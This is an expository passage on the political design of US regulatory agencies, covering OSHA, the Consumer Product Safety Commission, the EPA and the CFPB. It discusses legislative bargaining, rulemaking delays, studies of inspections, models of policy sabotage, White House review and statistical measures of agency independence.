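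President Johnson proposed a job safety law in January 1968. MacLaury recounts in *The Job Safety Law of 1970* that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce led industry's campaign against the powers the bill would give the Secretary of Labor. The bill never came to a vote. In 1969 President Nixon proposed that a five-member board set and enforce the rules instead. The Chamber supported his bill because it liked the board and because business had by then accepted that some law was inevitable. Nixon's bill also would have penalised only wilful, flagrant violators and would not have taken effect for three years.

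Unions opposed any board and wanted the programme in the Labor Department. Muskie (1970), a Democratic senator from Maine, told the Senate that such boards had been "cumbersome, inefficient, and overly responsive to business pressures." He also put into the record a letter in which supporters, including Johnson's labour secretary, attacked the "administrative fragmentation" in rival bills.

The agency's opponents asked for an independent board, while its supporters wanted to put it under a secretary whom a Republican president could dismiss at will. This is nearly the reverse of what Moe's general theory predicts. Both sides seem to have cared less about independence than about who would have influence over the agency under each arrangement.

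After the 1970 elections, Senate Republicans came within two votes of replacing the Democratic bill with Nixon's plan. Senator Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, then proposed that the Secretary of Labor set the standards while a separate commission heard appeals against enforcement. Senate Democrats and the administration accepted. The House passed a bill that the administration backed. But Democratic committee chairmen had picked liberal members for the conference committee that reconciled the two bills, and the committee adopted the Senate version almost unchanged.

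| Task | Johnson's bill, 1968 | Nixon's bill, 1969 | The 1970 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Secretary of Labor | Five-member board | Secretary of Labor |
| Inspecting workplaces | Secretary of Labor | Secretary of Labor | Secretary of Labor |
| Deciding disputed cases | Secretary of Labor | Five-member board | Review commission |
| Research | Health department | Health department | Health department |
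| State programmes | Could replace the federal one | Emphasised | Can replace the federal one if at least as effective |

Of these divisions, only the separate review commission clearly came from the bargain between the parties. Johnson's bill had already placed research in the health department. The health and labour departments had each wanted to run the whole programme. A joint task force deadlocked over this in 1966, and the White House's budget office then sided with the labour department. Business championed the states, but the bill that unions supported in 1968 already let states run their own programmes.

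### What each side wrote into the act

The *OSH Act of 1970* contains several provisions that pushed the new agency, OSHA, to act. The secretary had two years to adopt existing federal standards and industry's voluntary ones, without the usual procedure. For later standards, the act set deadlines totaling about fifteen months, plus the time for a hearing. Inspectors could arrive unannounced, and workers could request an inspection. For toxic substances, the secretary had to choose the standard that best ensured, as far as feasible, that no worker's health would suffer materially even after a lifetime of exposure.

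Some of these devices worked badly. OSHA adopted thousands of industry standards within months, including trivial ones that made it look ridiculous, and in 1978 it revoked more than 900 of them. In 1977, a federal appeals court ruled that the secretary could depart from the deadlines when other work seemed more urgent.

Employers got several chances to contest OSHA's decisions. Anyone can object to a proposed standard and ask for a public hearing, and anyone the final standard may hurt has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The court must uphold the labor secretary's findings if "substantial evidence" supports them, which is a stricter test than most agencies' rules have to meet. In 1974 an appeals court described the combination of informal hearings and this stricter test as a legislative compromise.

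An employer who receives a citation has fifteen working days to contest it. A judge hears the case, any one of the three commissioners can order a review of the decision, and the loser can then take the case to an appeals court. If the employer contests the citation in good faith, the period for fixing the hazard does not start until the commission issues a final order, so a dangerous machine may keep running while the case continues.

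Both sides shaped the rules for emergencies. The Senate bill let the secretary close a plant where workers were in imminent danger, but the conference committee removed that power. Under the act, an inspector who finds such a danger warns the employer and the workers and recommends action to the secretary, who has to ask a federal judge for an order. But if the secretary arbitrarily fails to ask, the workers can sue to force the request.

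### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972 to protect people from dangerous household goods. Consumer groups wanted an independent agency, while the Nixon administration wanted to put the work in the health department. Congress sided with the consumer groups on this point, and gave the five commissioners seven-year terms and protection from removal. Any member of the public could petition for a rule, and the commission had to answer within 120 days.

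The procedure for writing rules gave manufacturers a large role. Before drafting a mandatory standard itself, the commission had to invite outsiders to offer to do it, and trade associations were well placed to volunteer. Consumer groups could also use this "offeror process", and Consumers Union wrote the first draft of the lawn mower standard. In a doctoral thesis on the process, Weingast (1978) found the commission short of analytic capacity, which would have made it hard to judge the volunteers' submissions. Moe thought the commission's structure had little to do with making products safe and called it "a means of political attack and defense" (quoted in Wikisum).

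In 1981 Congress abolished the offeror process, but it also required the commission to rely on industry's voluntary standards where these would work and most manufacturers would follow them. Before issuing a mandatory rule, the commission had to find that the rule's benefits bore a reasonable relationship to its costs and that a less burdensome rule would not be adequate. It issued very few mandatory standards under this procedure.

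In 2008, after a wave of recalls of toys with lead paint, Congress told the Consumer Product Safety Commission to issue rules for cots, pushchairs and similar products on a fixed schedule, without the detailed findings it usually had to make. The commission has since issued more than twenty of these rules, dealing with similar hazards much faster than it had before. The simpler procedure does not explain all of the difference, because Congress also raised the commission's budget and most of these products already had voluntary standards to build on.

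### How long OSHA takes to write a rule

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, measured OSHA's delays in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). The 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months, ranging from 15 months to 19 years for a rule on scaffolds. The average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

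These figures probably understate some delays, because GAO counted from when OSHA publicly announced work on a standard or put it on its agenda. GAO counted under five years for a rule that required toilets and drinking water for farm workers, although the workers' advocates had first petitioned for it in 1972, fifteen years before OSHA issued it.

Officials and outside experts gave GAO three main reasons for the delays. First, Congress and presidents had added procedures, most of them in 1980 or later. One of these, a panel of small businesses that OSHA must consult before proposing certain rules, adds about eight months. Second, new political appointees, who typically stay for about three years, tend to change the agency's priorities. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 full-time staff, instead of the usual five or so, on a rule about repetitive strain injuries, and other work stalled.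 Congress cancelled the rule in 2001. Third, the substantial evidence test led OSHA to do much more research before issuing a standard.

Court rulings made this last problem worse. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on benzene because the agency had not shown that workers faced a "significant risk" under the old one. OSHA later tried to set or update limits for more than 400 air contaminants in a single rule. An appeals court struck down the rule in 1992 because OSHA had not justified the limit for each substance separately.

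OSHA can also issue an emergency standard at once if workers face grave danger, but must replace it with a permanent one within six months. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or overturned five at least in part. For the last, on asbestos, OSHA estimated that six months of tighter limits would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths, but the court found the estimate too uncertain.

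The 1970 act is only partly responsible for the delays. In 1974, under the same act, OSHA went from the first reports of a rare liver cancer among vinyl chloride workers to a permanent exposure limit in less than a year. GAO also found that nine standards for which Congress or a court had set deadlines took an average of 55 months, about half as long as the others. OSHA can evidently work faster when someone makes it, although Congress may have set deadlines mainly for rules that were easier to write.

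### Whether inspections prevent injuries

An agency with slow rules can still be useful. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, matched each of 409 Californian workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with a similar workplace that was eligible but not picked. Random selection mattered because inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, which would make a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected ones misleading. Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on sales, wages, employment or firm survival.

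California runs its own programme in place of OSHA's, so that study is evidence about the state enforcement that business had favoured. In a later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used lotteries that OSHA itself had held to choose which dangerous workplaces to inspect. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of 9 percent, and that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

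The federal result is less certain than these figures suggest. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, reports the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years, but the result just missed statistical significance. On this estimate, each inspection prevented about 0.8 injuries, a conservative figure because OSHA later inspected some of the comparison workplaces too. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented ($1,400 on the higher estimate).

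OSHA's opponents therefore did not stop it from protecting workers. We cannot learn from the trials how many more injuries OSHA would have prevented without the 1970 compromise.

### Inferring intent from structure

An agency can be slow and divided even if nobody wanted it to fail. Suppose we think an agency is equally likely to have been designed by saboteurs or by honest designers. If 80 percent of sabotaged agencies and 60 percent of honestly designed ones have a separate appeals body, finding one raises the probability of sabotage only from 50 to 57 percent.

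Evidence about the bargaining can be much more informative. Suppose we also find a memo in which lobbyists describe the appeals body as a way to stop fines. If such memos turn up for 40 percent of sabotaged agencies and 5 percent of the others, the probability of sabotage rises to about 91 percent.

The evidence about OSHA's review commission is much weaker than such a memo. Business wanted to take power away from the Labor Department, and unions fought hard to keep it there. But an employer could sincerely object to a secretary who wrote the rule, brought the charge and judged the case. In 1977 Congress passed a much tougher mine safety law, with strong union support, and gave mine operators a separate review commission too. This suggests that many people who wanted effective enforcement also thought such a commission was fair.

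Legislators may also divide an agency's work to control it. *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting 2002) models a legislature that cannot see how an agency spends its money and has to decide whether to give two tasks to one agency or two. Suppose Congress wants to spend 50 on inspections and 50 on research, and the Labor Department would rather spend 80 and 20. Separate agencies with separate budgets prevent the department from moving research money to inspections. If an agency wants to do less of both tasks than the legislature wants, the legislature may do better with a single agency, because it can offer a reward for succeeding at both. On this account, a legislature that wants good research might separate it from enforcement even when no opponents are involved in the decision.

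Separation still has drawbacks. GAO found that OSHA had not consistently drawn on the research institute's expertise. The Mine Safety and Health Administration also depends on the institute, but a research group there works only on mining. Courts also apply a more lenient test to the mining agency's rules than to OSHA's, and its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year. Because the agencies differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show how much any one difference matters, but separate research is clearly workable.

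Much of OSHA's weakness comes from limited money. The agency covers more than 8 million worksites and can inspect only a small fraction of them each year. But Congress sets its budget annually, so opponents may be the reason it is small. Since the 1970s, Congress has also used annual funding laws to stop OSHA from enforcing its rules on most farms with ten or fewer employees.

Technical difficulty seems to explain less about how long a standard takes than one might expect. Several experts told GAO that health standards are harder to write than safety standards because they require evidence about disease. Yet safety standards took longer, averaging eight and a half years, compared with about six years and four months for health standards. Congress and the courts set time frames for a larger share of the health standards, which may account for part of the gap.

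Court rulings, rather than deliberate sabotage, may explain the agency's weakness, because no one in 1970 could have known how judges would read the act. But industry groups brought the benzene case under the act, which gave them the right to challenge rules in court. Opponents have reason to seek such a right if they expect to win some cases, even if they cannot predict which rules a court will overturn.

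Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, conclude from a review of the research that every design involves tradeoffs and that structure does not fully determine how a regulator performs; management also matters. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* quotes a GAO official as saying that in some cases "we were not able to tell why" OSHA took so long. If auditors with access to the agency's staff could not explain a delay, its length is poor evidence of what legislators intended decades earlier.

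### A model of open sabotage

Opponents may also interfere with an agency after it begins work, sometimes openly. Open sabotage seems a risky way to win elections, because voters might blame the saboteur. Hirsch and Kastellec (2022), in *A theory of policy sabotage*, work out when it can succeed. In their model, an officeholder of unknown ability carries out a policy, and a saboteur, who may be a bureaucrat or the opposition party, can make it fail without any direct loss to itself. Voters see both the sabotage and the outcome, then decide whether to re-elect the officeholder. The saboteur also likes successful policies, but would prefer a different officeholder.

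Suppose an officeholder is equally likely to be able or weak. An able officeholder's policy succeeds 80 percent of the time, and a weak one's succeeds 40 percent of the time. A success raises voters' estimate of the chance that the officeholder is able from 50 to 67 percent, and a failure lowers it from 50 to 25 percent. If the saboteur knows no more about the officeholder's ability than voters do, voters learn nothing from sabotage and their estimate stays at 50 percent.

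If voters require at least 60 percent to re-elect, the officeholder needs a success to survive, and a saboteur who prevents one reduces the chance of re-election from 60 percent to zero. If voters require only 40 percent, sabotage backfires, because it removes the risk of a genuine failure and guarantees re-election. If they require 70 percent or only 20, the policy's outcome doesn't affect the election, so sabotage would destroy something useful without changing who wins. Sabotage therefore makes sense only against a somewhat unpopular officeholder, and only if the saboteur wants a change of government enough to give up a possible success.

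A saboteur who knows the officeholder's ability can reveal information about it by acting. If the requirement stays at 60 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the saboteur blocks an able officeholder half the time and a weak one a third of the time. Seeing sabotage then raises voters' estimate that the officeholder is able from 50 to 60 percent. The saboteur still uses it because voters would re-elect the officeholder even more often after a success. The same numbers also allow other equilibria, including one in which the saboteur always acts and one in which the saboteur never does.

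Hirsch and Kastellec's model is about carrying out a policy, so it does not explain why opponents ask for a review commission. It does suggest that an opposition party might damage even a policy it likes in order to win the next election. Moe's account lacks this motive, since his factories oppose the regulator because it will fine them. The two accounts also differ on what voters see. Few voters would recognise a clause about appeals as sabotage, so opponents risk less by changing an agency's structure than by interfering openly.

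Gieczewski and Li's *Dynamic Policy Sabotage* (2022) finds that the threat of sabotage also leads officeholders to abandon unpopular proposals. Some of the opponents' influence would then not appear in any statute, because the agency they feared never reached a vote.

### Both agencies in 2025 and 2026

Presidents can direct sabotage from inside an agency. The law professor David Noll argues in *Administrative Sabotage* that agencies try to kill their own programmes because presidents ask them to, usually when the law is too difficult to repeal. The divisions in the 1970 act give a president several places to do this.

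In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services sent layoff notices to most of the staff at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research institute, as part of a wider reorganisation. It took some of them back within weeks and reversed the remaining layoffs in January 2026. The Department of Labor, which relies on NIOSH's research, had no authority over the decision.

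The review commission can stop deciding cases if the president and the Senate neglect to fill its seats. It needs two members to decide a case, and it has gone without two for at least two and a half years, since one member's term ended in April 2023. It had no members from April 2025 until the Senate confirmed one that October. A single member can order a review of a judge's decision, which keeps the decision from becoming final, but cannot decide the case. An employer who gets such a review may not have to pay the fine or fix the hazard until the president and the Senate fill another seat.

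OSHA itself remained slow to set standards. Unions and advocacy groups petitioned in 2011 for an emergency rule to protect workers from extreme heat. OSHA proposed an ordinary rule in 2024 and was still holding hearings on it in the summer of 2025. That July it also proposed dozens of changes to loosen or remove existing requirements.

The CPSC, which Congress had tried to protect from presidents, fared worse. President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in May 2025 and a Republican left in August, leaving one commissioner to run the five-seat agency. The White House also asked Congress to abolish the commission and move its work into the Department of Health and Human Services, the successor to the department where Nixon had wanted it.

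## How Congress and presidents each added controls to the EPA

President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970 by merging existing offices. Most of the contest over its structure came afterward, whereas rivals had bargained over the structure of OSHA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission before those agencies existed. Congress added controls that force the EPA to act, and presidents added controls that let them delay or change its rules. Neither side has managed to remove the other's controls. Moe called the result "a confounding mixture of congressional and presidential bureaucracy" (quoted in Wikisum).

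### Nixon's plan

Before the EPA existed, the Interior Department handled water pollution, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare handled air pollution and solid waste, and the Department of Agriculture handled pesticides. The EPA's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* (1970), which includes Nixon's message to Congress, lists the programmes that moved to the new agency. The EPA also gained the power to set general limits on radiation in the environment. The health department kept workplace health and medical radiation, and the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, stayed separate.

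Nixon told Congress that he normally opposed new independent agencies. He made an exception for the EPA because each department's main job, such as promoting farming or transport, affected its view of pollution. A department that set environmental standards would also be judging other departments, which might doubt its fairness. The President's Advisory Council on Executive Organization had given him this advice in its *Ash Council Memo* (1970), after considering a natural resources department, a bureau within the health department and a small body that only set standards. Nixon also had a political reason, since Senator Muskie, a likely opponent in 1972, had already proposed an independent pollution agency.

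The EPA was "independent" only in that it was outside the departments. The president could dismiss its single administrator at any time. Neither Nixon's message nor the memo discusses a commission. But in 1971 the same council recommended replacing several regulatory commissions with single administrators, because it thought commissions were slow and no single person was accountable for their decisions. A single head also gave the president more control, and the memo promised Nixon "a strong and flexible instrument".

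The plan merged offices but not the laws they carried out. The council had advised against organising the agency around air, water and land, because controlling pollution in one of these often moves it to another. A filter that cleans smoke, for example, leaves solid waste. But Congress continued to write separate laws for air, water and waste, and the EPA still has separate offices for them.

### Deadlines that outsiders can enforce

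The EPA opened on December 2, 1970, and Nixon signed a much stronger Clean Air Act on December 31. Environmental groups had reason to distrust an administrator whom the president could dismiss, and they were also unsure of Congress. In the spring of 1970, Ralph Nader's associates had accused Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the Senate's work on pollution, of being too soft on industry. His clean air bill then became stricter.

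The act gave the EPA 30 days to propose national air quality standards and another 90 to make them final. States had nine months to write plans for meeting the standards, and the EPA had four months to approve or reject the plans. Congress also set one target itself, a 90 percent cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 1975.

After giving 60 days' notice, any person could sue the administrator for missing a deadline or neglecting another duty the act required. Courts could make the government pay the plaintiffs' legal costs. A citizen suit goes to a judge, so unlike fire-alarm oversight, it does not depend on sympathetic politicians.

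Even so, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute found in 1985 that the EPA had met only about 14 percent of its deadlines. Carmakers won repeated postponements and did not have to make the full emissions cuts in new cars until the early 1980s.

Congress added a stronger control in 1984, after the Reagan administration had cut the EPA's budget and Anne Gorsuch, Reagan's first EPA administrator, had resigned during a scandal over toxic waste. If the agency missed the deadlines for writing treatment standards for hazardous wastes, a ban on putting those wastes in the ground would take effect automatically. This gave industry a reason to want the EPA to finish the standards. The agency issued the last of them in May 1990, just as the final ban was due.

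### A missed deadline for soot

Fine particulate matter, or soot, consists of particles small enough to get deep into the lungs. On February 7, 2024, the EPA lowered its annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 9. A new limit has little effect until the EPA designates the areas that violate it. States must then write clean-up plans for those areas, and large new sources of soot there must offset their emissions. The Clean Air Act gives the EPA two years to make the designations, so the deadline was February 7, 2026.

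*Alliance of Nurses for Healthy Environments v. Zeldin* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the EPA missed the deadline. In 2024 the agency planned to finish its designations a day early. It had the monitoring data it needed by June 2025, and 45 states sent in recommendations. But the Trump administration opposed the limit, and in November 2025 the EPA asked an appeals court to strike it down. The EPA had made no designations when the deadline passed.

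Health and environmental groups sued on April 13, 2026, and ten states and several local governments followed eleven days later. The EPA barely disputed that it had missed the deadline. It asked the judge to wait for the appeals court and at first refused to estimate how long the work would take. When the judge gave it one more chance to give an estimate, it asked for 18 months, including two for final review and a signature. The plaintiffs wanted 150 days and pointed out that only 73 counties violated the limit. On July 17, Judge Haywood Gilliam ordered the EPA to finish by February 6, 2027, about 200 days later. That date still stood in mid-November, according to *EPA PM2.5 Ruling Sets 2027 Compliance Path* (Jones, 2026).

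The lawsuit turned an open-ended delay into a one-year delay. An area has until the end of the sixth calendar year after its designation to meet the limit, so areas that should have had to comply by the end of 2032 will have until the end of 2033.

The judge also refused to make the designations take effect immediately, because the act sets no effective date and courts can enforce only the steps that Congress spelled out.

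### White House review

Nixon's staff began reviewing the EPA's rules within a year of its opening. In October 1971 his budget director, George Shultz, told agencies to submit environmental, health and safety rules to the budget office before proposing them. The budget office then asked other departments for objections, including Commerce, which was sympathetic to industry. The instruction covered several agencies, but the budget office applied it almost entirely to the EPA.

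Presidents Ford and Carter asked agencies for more economic analysis. In February 1981 President Reagan ordered them not to issue a rule unless its benefits outweighed its costs, as far as the law allowed. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit of the budget office, could delay a rule while it checked this. President Clinton's 1993 order limited the review to significant rules, normally gave the office 90 days to finish it, and asked only that benefits "justify" costs. Later presidents have kept this system and added to it. In January 2025 President Trump told agencies to pick ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one.

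These controls rest on executive orders, so a president can change them immediately. The orders also bar anyone from enforcing them in court. The controls work because the president can dismiss an administrator who ignores them.

### Instructions that conflict

The two sets of controls conflict most directly over cost. The Clean Air Act requires national air standards to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) explains that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets them. But the presidential orders require the agency to estimate the costs and benefits of the same standards. The EPA usually does the analysis but doesn't use it to choose the limit.

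The statute takes precedence over the orders, which apply only as far as the law allows, but an administrator may still find the president harder to defy than the statute. In 2011 Lisa Jackson, President Obama's administrator, wanted to lower the limit for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, from 75 parts per billion to 70. Obama asked her to withdraw the rule, citing the burden of regulation during a weak economy, and she did. The act requires the EPA to review each air standard every five years, and the agency missed its 2013 deadline for ozone. Environmental groups sued, a judge set a new deadline of October 1, 2015, and the EPA adopted the limit of 70 that day.

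White House review can also make the EPA miss a legal deadline. Congress told the agency to issue rules for certain hazardous waste tanks by March 1985, and the White House budget office held them up past that date. In 1986 a federal judge ruled that the office could not use its review to delay rules beyond a deadline set by statute. When a review runs past such a deadline, the EPA must either break the law by waiting or disobey the president by issuing the rule without approval.

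Congress's own demands can also conflict. Suppose the EPA has enough staff to write ten rules a year and the statutes require fourteen. It will miss four deadlines however loyal it is, and whoever sues first will largely decide which rules it writes next. In the soot case, the agency argued that it needed more time partly because of other court-ordered deadlines. Judge Gilliam called these challenges "self-inflicted". That seems fair for soot, since the agency had spent months trying to avoid the work, but it is less fair as a general description because Congress sets both the deadlines and the budget.

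### Whether the controls improved the rules

A defender of these controls would say they are ordinary checks and balances. Deadlines stop an agency from ignoring its duties, citizen suits let people affected by pollution hold it to the law, and presidents make it consider costs that environmental statutes often leave out.

Lead in petrol is a good example of cost-benefit analysis improving a rule. In 1982 the Reagan administration was considering looser limits. EPA economists then estimated that removing most of the remaining lead would produce benefits worth several times its cost, and in 1985 the agency cut the limit by about 90 percent, effective January 1986. Their figures probably helped persuade a White House that wanted fewer rules. In 1997 Richard Morgenstern, a former head of policy analysis at the EPA, collected twelve case studies of this kind and concluded that economic analysis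 had improved all the rules. Many of the contributors had worked on the rules they were judging, though, so they may have been generous.

Congress's scientific check on the EPA has worked less well than it might. Since 1977 a committee of outside scientists has advised the agency on air standards, and the agency must explain any important departure from their advice. But the EPA administrator appoints the committee's members. The committee split over the soot limit before Trump's first administration kept it at 12 micrograms per cubic meter in 2020. President Biden's administrator replaced the members in 2021, and the new committee agreed unanimously that the limit was too high. New studies had appeared by then, so the advice may not have changed because the members did. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the new committee.

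The EPA reports that combined emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78 percent between 1970 and 2020, while the economy grew to almost four times its size. Some of this fall would have happened anyway as factories modernised, but the economists Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone found that soot and infant deaths fell sharply in counties where the 1970 act imposed stricter controls, compared with other counties. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker attributed most of the 60 percent fall in manufacturers' emissions between 1990 and 2008 to regulation.

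Moe was therefore too pessimistic if he meant that such an agency can hardly work. The county comparison suggests that one of Congress's controls, the designation of dirty areas, did a lot of good. We cannot tell whether a simpler agency would have cleaned the air faster or at lower cost, because there is no EPA without these controls to compare.

### The EPA in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development and that the agency's staff would fall to about 12,400, 23 percent fewer than in January. A smaller science office would report to the administrator. The Ash Council had warned in 1970 that standards need a sound research base. But Nixon's plan made the EPA easy to reorganise without a new law, because it gave most of the agency's powers to the administrator personally and let the administrator assign them to any part of the agency.

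The administration also changed how the EPA counts benefits. In January 2026 the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health gains from reducing soot and ozone, starting with a rule on gas turbines. Analysts still estimate the costs in dollars, so a rule that saves many lives can now look as if it only costs money.

The largest repeal concerned greenhouse gases. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health, along with the limits for new vehicles that depended on it. Jones (2026), in *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules*, reports that the EPA proposed the repeal in July 2025 and that the final rule took effect on April 20, 2026, so the required procedure delayed the administration by less than nine months. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* notes that courts had not yet decided whether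 the agency could abandon climate regulation altogether.

The EPA tried to undo its 2024 soot limit without writing a new rule. It told the appeals court that the limit was unlawful because the agency had ignored costs, and called the question of a replacement "irrelevant". The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes* describes this as part of a broader effort to avoid notice-and-comment rulemaking. On June 26, 2026, the court upheld the limit because the Supreme Court had already held that the EPA could not consider costs when setting such limits. The limit would probably have passed a cost-benefit test anyway. Earthjustice, which represented groups defending the limit, cites the EPA's own estimate in *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard*: net benefits as high as $46 billion by 2032, with costs roughly a tenth as large.

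The court also rejected an argument by industry groups and the EPA that the agency could not revise an air standard between its five-year reviews without another thorough review. As a lawyer at Bracewell (2026) pointed out, the current EPA can now reconsider the soot limit without such a review. It would still have to justify any new limit on health grounds alone.

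## Measuring insulation and testing when legislators choose it

The histories of OSHA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) show much about who asked for which controls, but these are famous cases that researchers chose partly because people fought so hard over them. To test whether coalitions usually insulate their agencies when the theory predicts they will, political scientists have compared dozens or hundreds of agencies at once. This requires numerical measures of how insulated each agency is and how much its creators had to fear from whoever would run it.

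### From one feature to a scale

Lawyers have traditionally classified an agency as independent if its head has for-cause removal protection and as executive otherwise. This test is easy to code, but Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, showed that it does not match what people mean by "independent". They searched the statutes of both kinds of agency for seven features: removal protection, a fixed term, a board at the top, party balance, power to run its own lawsuits, power to send budgets and comments to Congress without White House clearance, and power to decide individual cases. No feature appeared in every agency that people call independent. For example, the statute of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, contains no explicit removal protection. Many executive agencies had some of the seven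 features.

Datla and Revesz concluded that agencies lie on a continuum, and argued that this weakens the case for reading removal protection into a statute that does not mention it, as the Supreme Court did in *Wiener v. United States* (1958). If insulating features do not reliably occur together, courts have little reason to infer a missing one from the others.

A researcher who accepts that insulation is a continuum could count an agency's insulating features, but a count gives every feature the same weight. A fixed term adds a full point even when it provides almost no insulation because the official lacks removal protection.

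Selin (2015), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, estimated the weights instead, using 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies and bureaus. The model assumes that each agency has some level of independence nobody can observe directly, and that each feature is an imperfect sign of it. Roughly,

feature j of agency i = β₀ⱼ + β₁ⱼ × (independence of agency i) + error.

A computer then searches for the weights (the β₁ terms) and levels of independence that best fit the features the agencies actually have. If boards, staggered terms and quorum rules usually occur in the same agencies, all three get large weights. A feature whose presence is unrelated to the others gets a small weight. The independence scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, and each has a margin of error.

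Selin's 2013 working paper put 27 of the features into the model and produced two scales. One covers who runs the agency, including boards, terms, removal and required qualifications. The other covers who can review the agency's decisions. An agency scores higher on the second scale if it can bypass the White House budget office, has its own source of money or can go to court on its own. The two scales are only modestly correlated, at about 0.4.

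Under the estimated weights, an agency scores higher if it has an inspector general, must get outside approval or has a chair whom the president selects, although each of these would seem to make it easier to control. Selin suggests that Congress adds such checks to agencies that are otherwise independent. That is plausible, but it means a high score partly measures how much an agency resembles other independent agencies.

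Hanretty and Koop (2012) applied the same approach beyond the United States in *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies*. They thought earlier indices had conceptual and methodological flaws, so they modelled independence as an unobserved trait of 175 regulators worldwide.

### What the measures make of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The CFPB, as Congress designed it in 2010, gets a different answer from almost every measure.

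| Measure | Result for the bureau |
|---|---|
| For-cause protection | Independent |
| A board at the top | Not independent |
| Count of Datla and Revesz's features | Five of seven |
| Selin's scale for who runs the agency | −0.72, near the bottom of 321 |
| Selin's scale for who can review its decisions | 4.03, the highest of 321 |

The CFPB's score, the lowest of these results, is hard to accept. On the same scale, the Federal Trade Commission scores 0.85 and the EPA, whose administrator the president could always dismiss, scores −0.36. The margin of error is large enough that the CFPB and the EPA might really be equal. But the bureau also ranks close to the Office of Acquisition Policy (−0.79), a unit that writes purchasing rules and has no statutory guarantee that it will continue to exist. The bureau's place inside the Federal Reserve lowers its score, though I doubt this is enough to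 cancel out its director's five-year term and removal protection.

Measures based on statutes can also miss court rulings. The Supreme Court struck down the director's protection in 2020, but the words are still in the United States Code, so anyone who codes agencies from the Code, as Selin did, would still count it. The bureau also had the top score for freedom from review, but an acting director halted most of its work in 2025. Selin had warned of this kind of problem. The SEC scored high on both scales, at 1.05 and 3.42, yet its policy after the 2008 financial crisis reflected the president's preferences.

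To test whether the scores reflected agencies' independence in practice, Selin compared them with the survey of federal executives that Clinton and colleagues had also used. Across 86 agencies, officials reported less influence from the White House and from both parties in Congress when statutes limited review of their agency's decisions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's estimate of White House influence was 3.7 for an agency structured like the White House drug policy office and 2.5 for one structured like the Federal Reserve.

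Limits on who could run the agency made no detectable difference. Selin attributes this to loyal appointees doing what the president wants without any intervention for the staff to notice. If so, the survey would not measure the kind of control that removal protection is meant to prevent.

Feinstein (2019) studied committee oversight hearings and found that independent agencies appear more independent of Congress as well as the president. A legislator who insulates an agency therefore seems to give up some of Congress's influence over it, even if the aim is only to limit the president's.

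### Lewis's conditional claim

Legal writers who said that Congress insulates agencies from hostile presidents relied mainly on David Lewis's 2003 book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*. Lewis studied agencies set up between 1946 and 1997 and recorded where each was located in the government and whether it had each of four other insulating features, such as a board or fixed terms for its leaders.

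Lewis argued that members of Congress want more insulation the more they disagree with the president, and that they think about later presidents as well as the current one. He also argued that the harder it is for members to agree among themselves, the more likely the president is to get the design he prefers. Lewis used divided government, in which the president's party lacks control of at least one chamber, as a sign of disagreement with the president. He used the president's approval rating to indicate how long that party might keep the office, and the size of the House majority to indicate how easily Congress could agree.

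Divided government raised the chance of insulation only when the opposition's majority was large enough, usually between 57 and 63 percent of the House (roughly 248 to 274 seats). With smaller majorities, the estimated effect was negative.

An invented example shows how one factor can either raise or lower the chance of insulation. Suppose Congress insulates 30 percent of new agencies under unified government. Under divided government, it also insulates 30 percent when the opposition holds 60 percent of House seats, and the rate rises or falls by 2 percentage points for each point the opposition's share is above or below 60. Divided government then lowers the chance of insulation to 20 percent when the opposition has 55 percent of the seats, and raises it to 40 percent when the opposition has 65. A regression on these numbers would list an effect of minus 120 points for divided government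 "by itself", but that is the effect when the opposition holds no House seats, which doesn't describe any real Congress.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission fits Lewis's claim well. In 1972 Democrats held about 59 percent of the House and created an independent commission, although President Nixon wanted the health department to do the work. OSHA only appears to fit. It got no board of its own in 1970, when Democrats held just 56 percent of the House, but the Democrats had opposed a board, so a lack of votes cannot explain the result.

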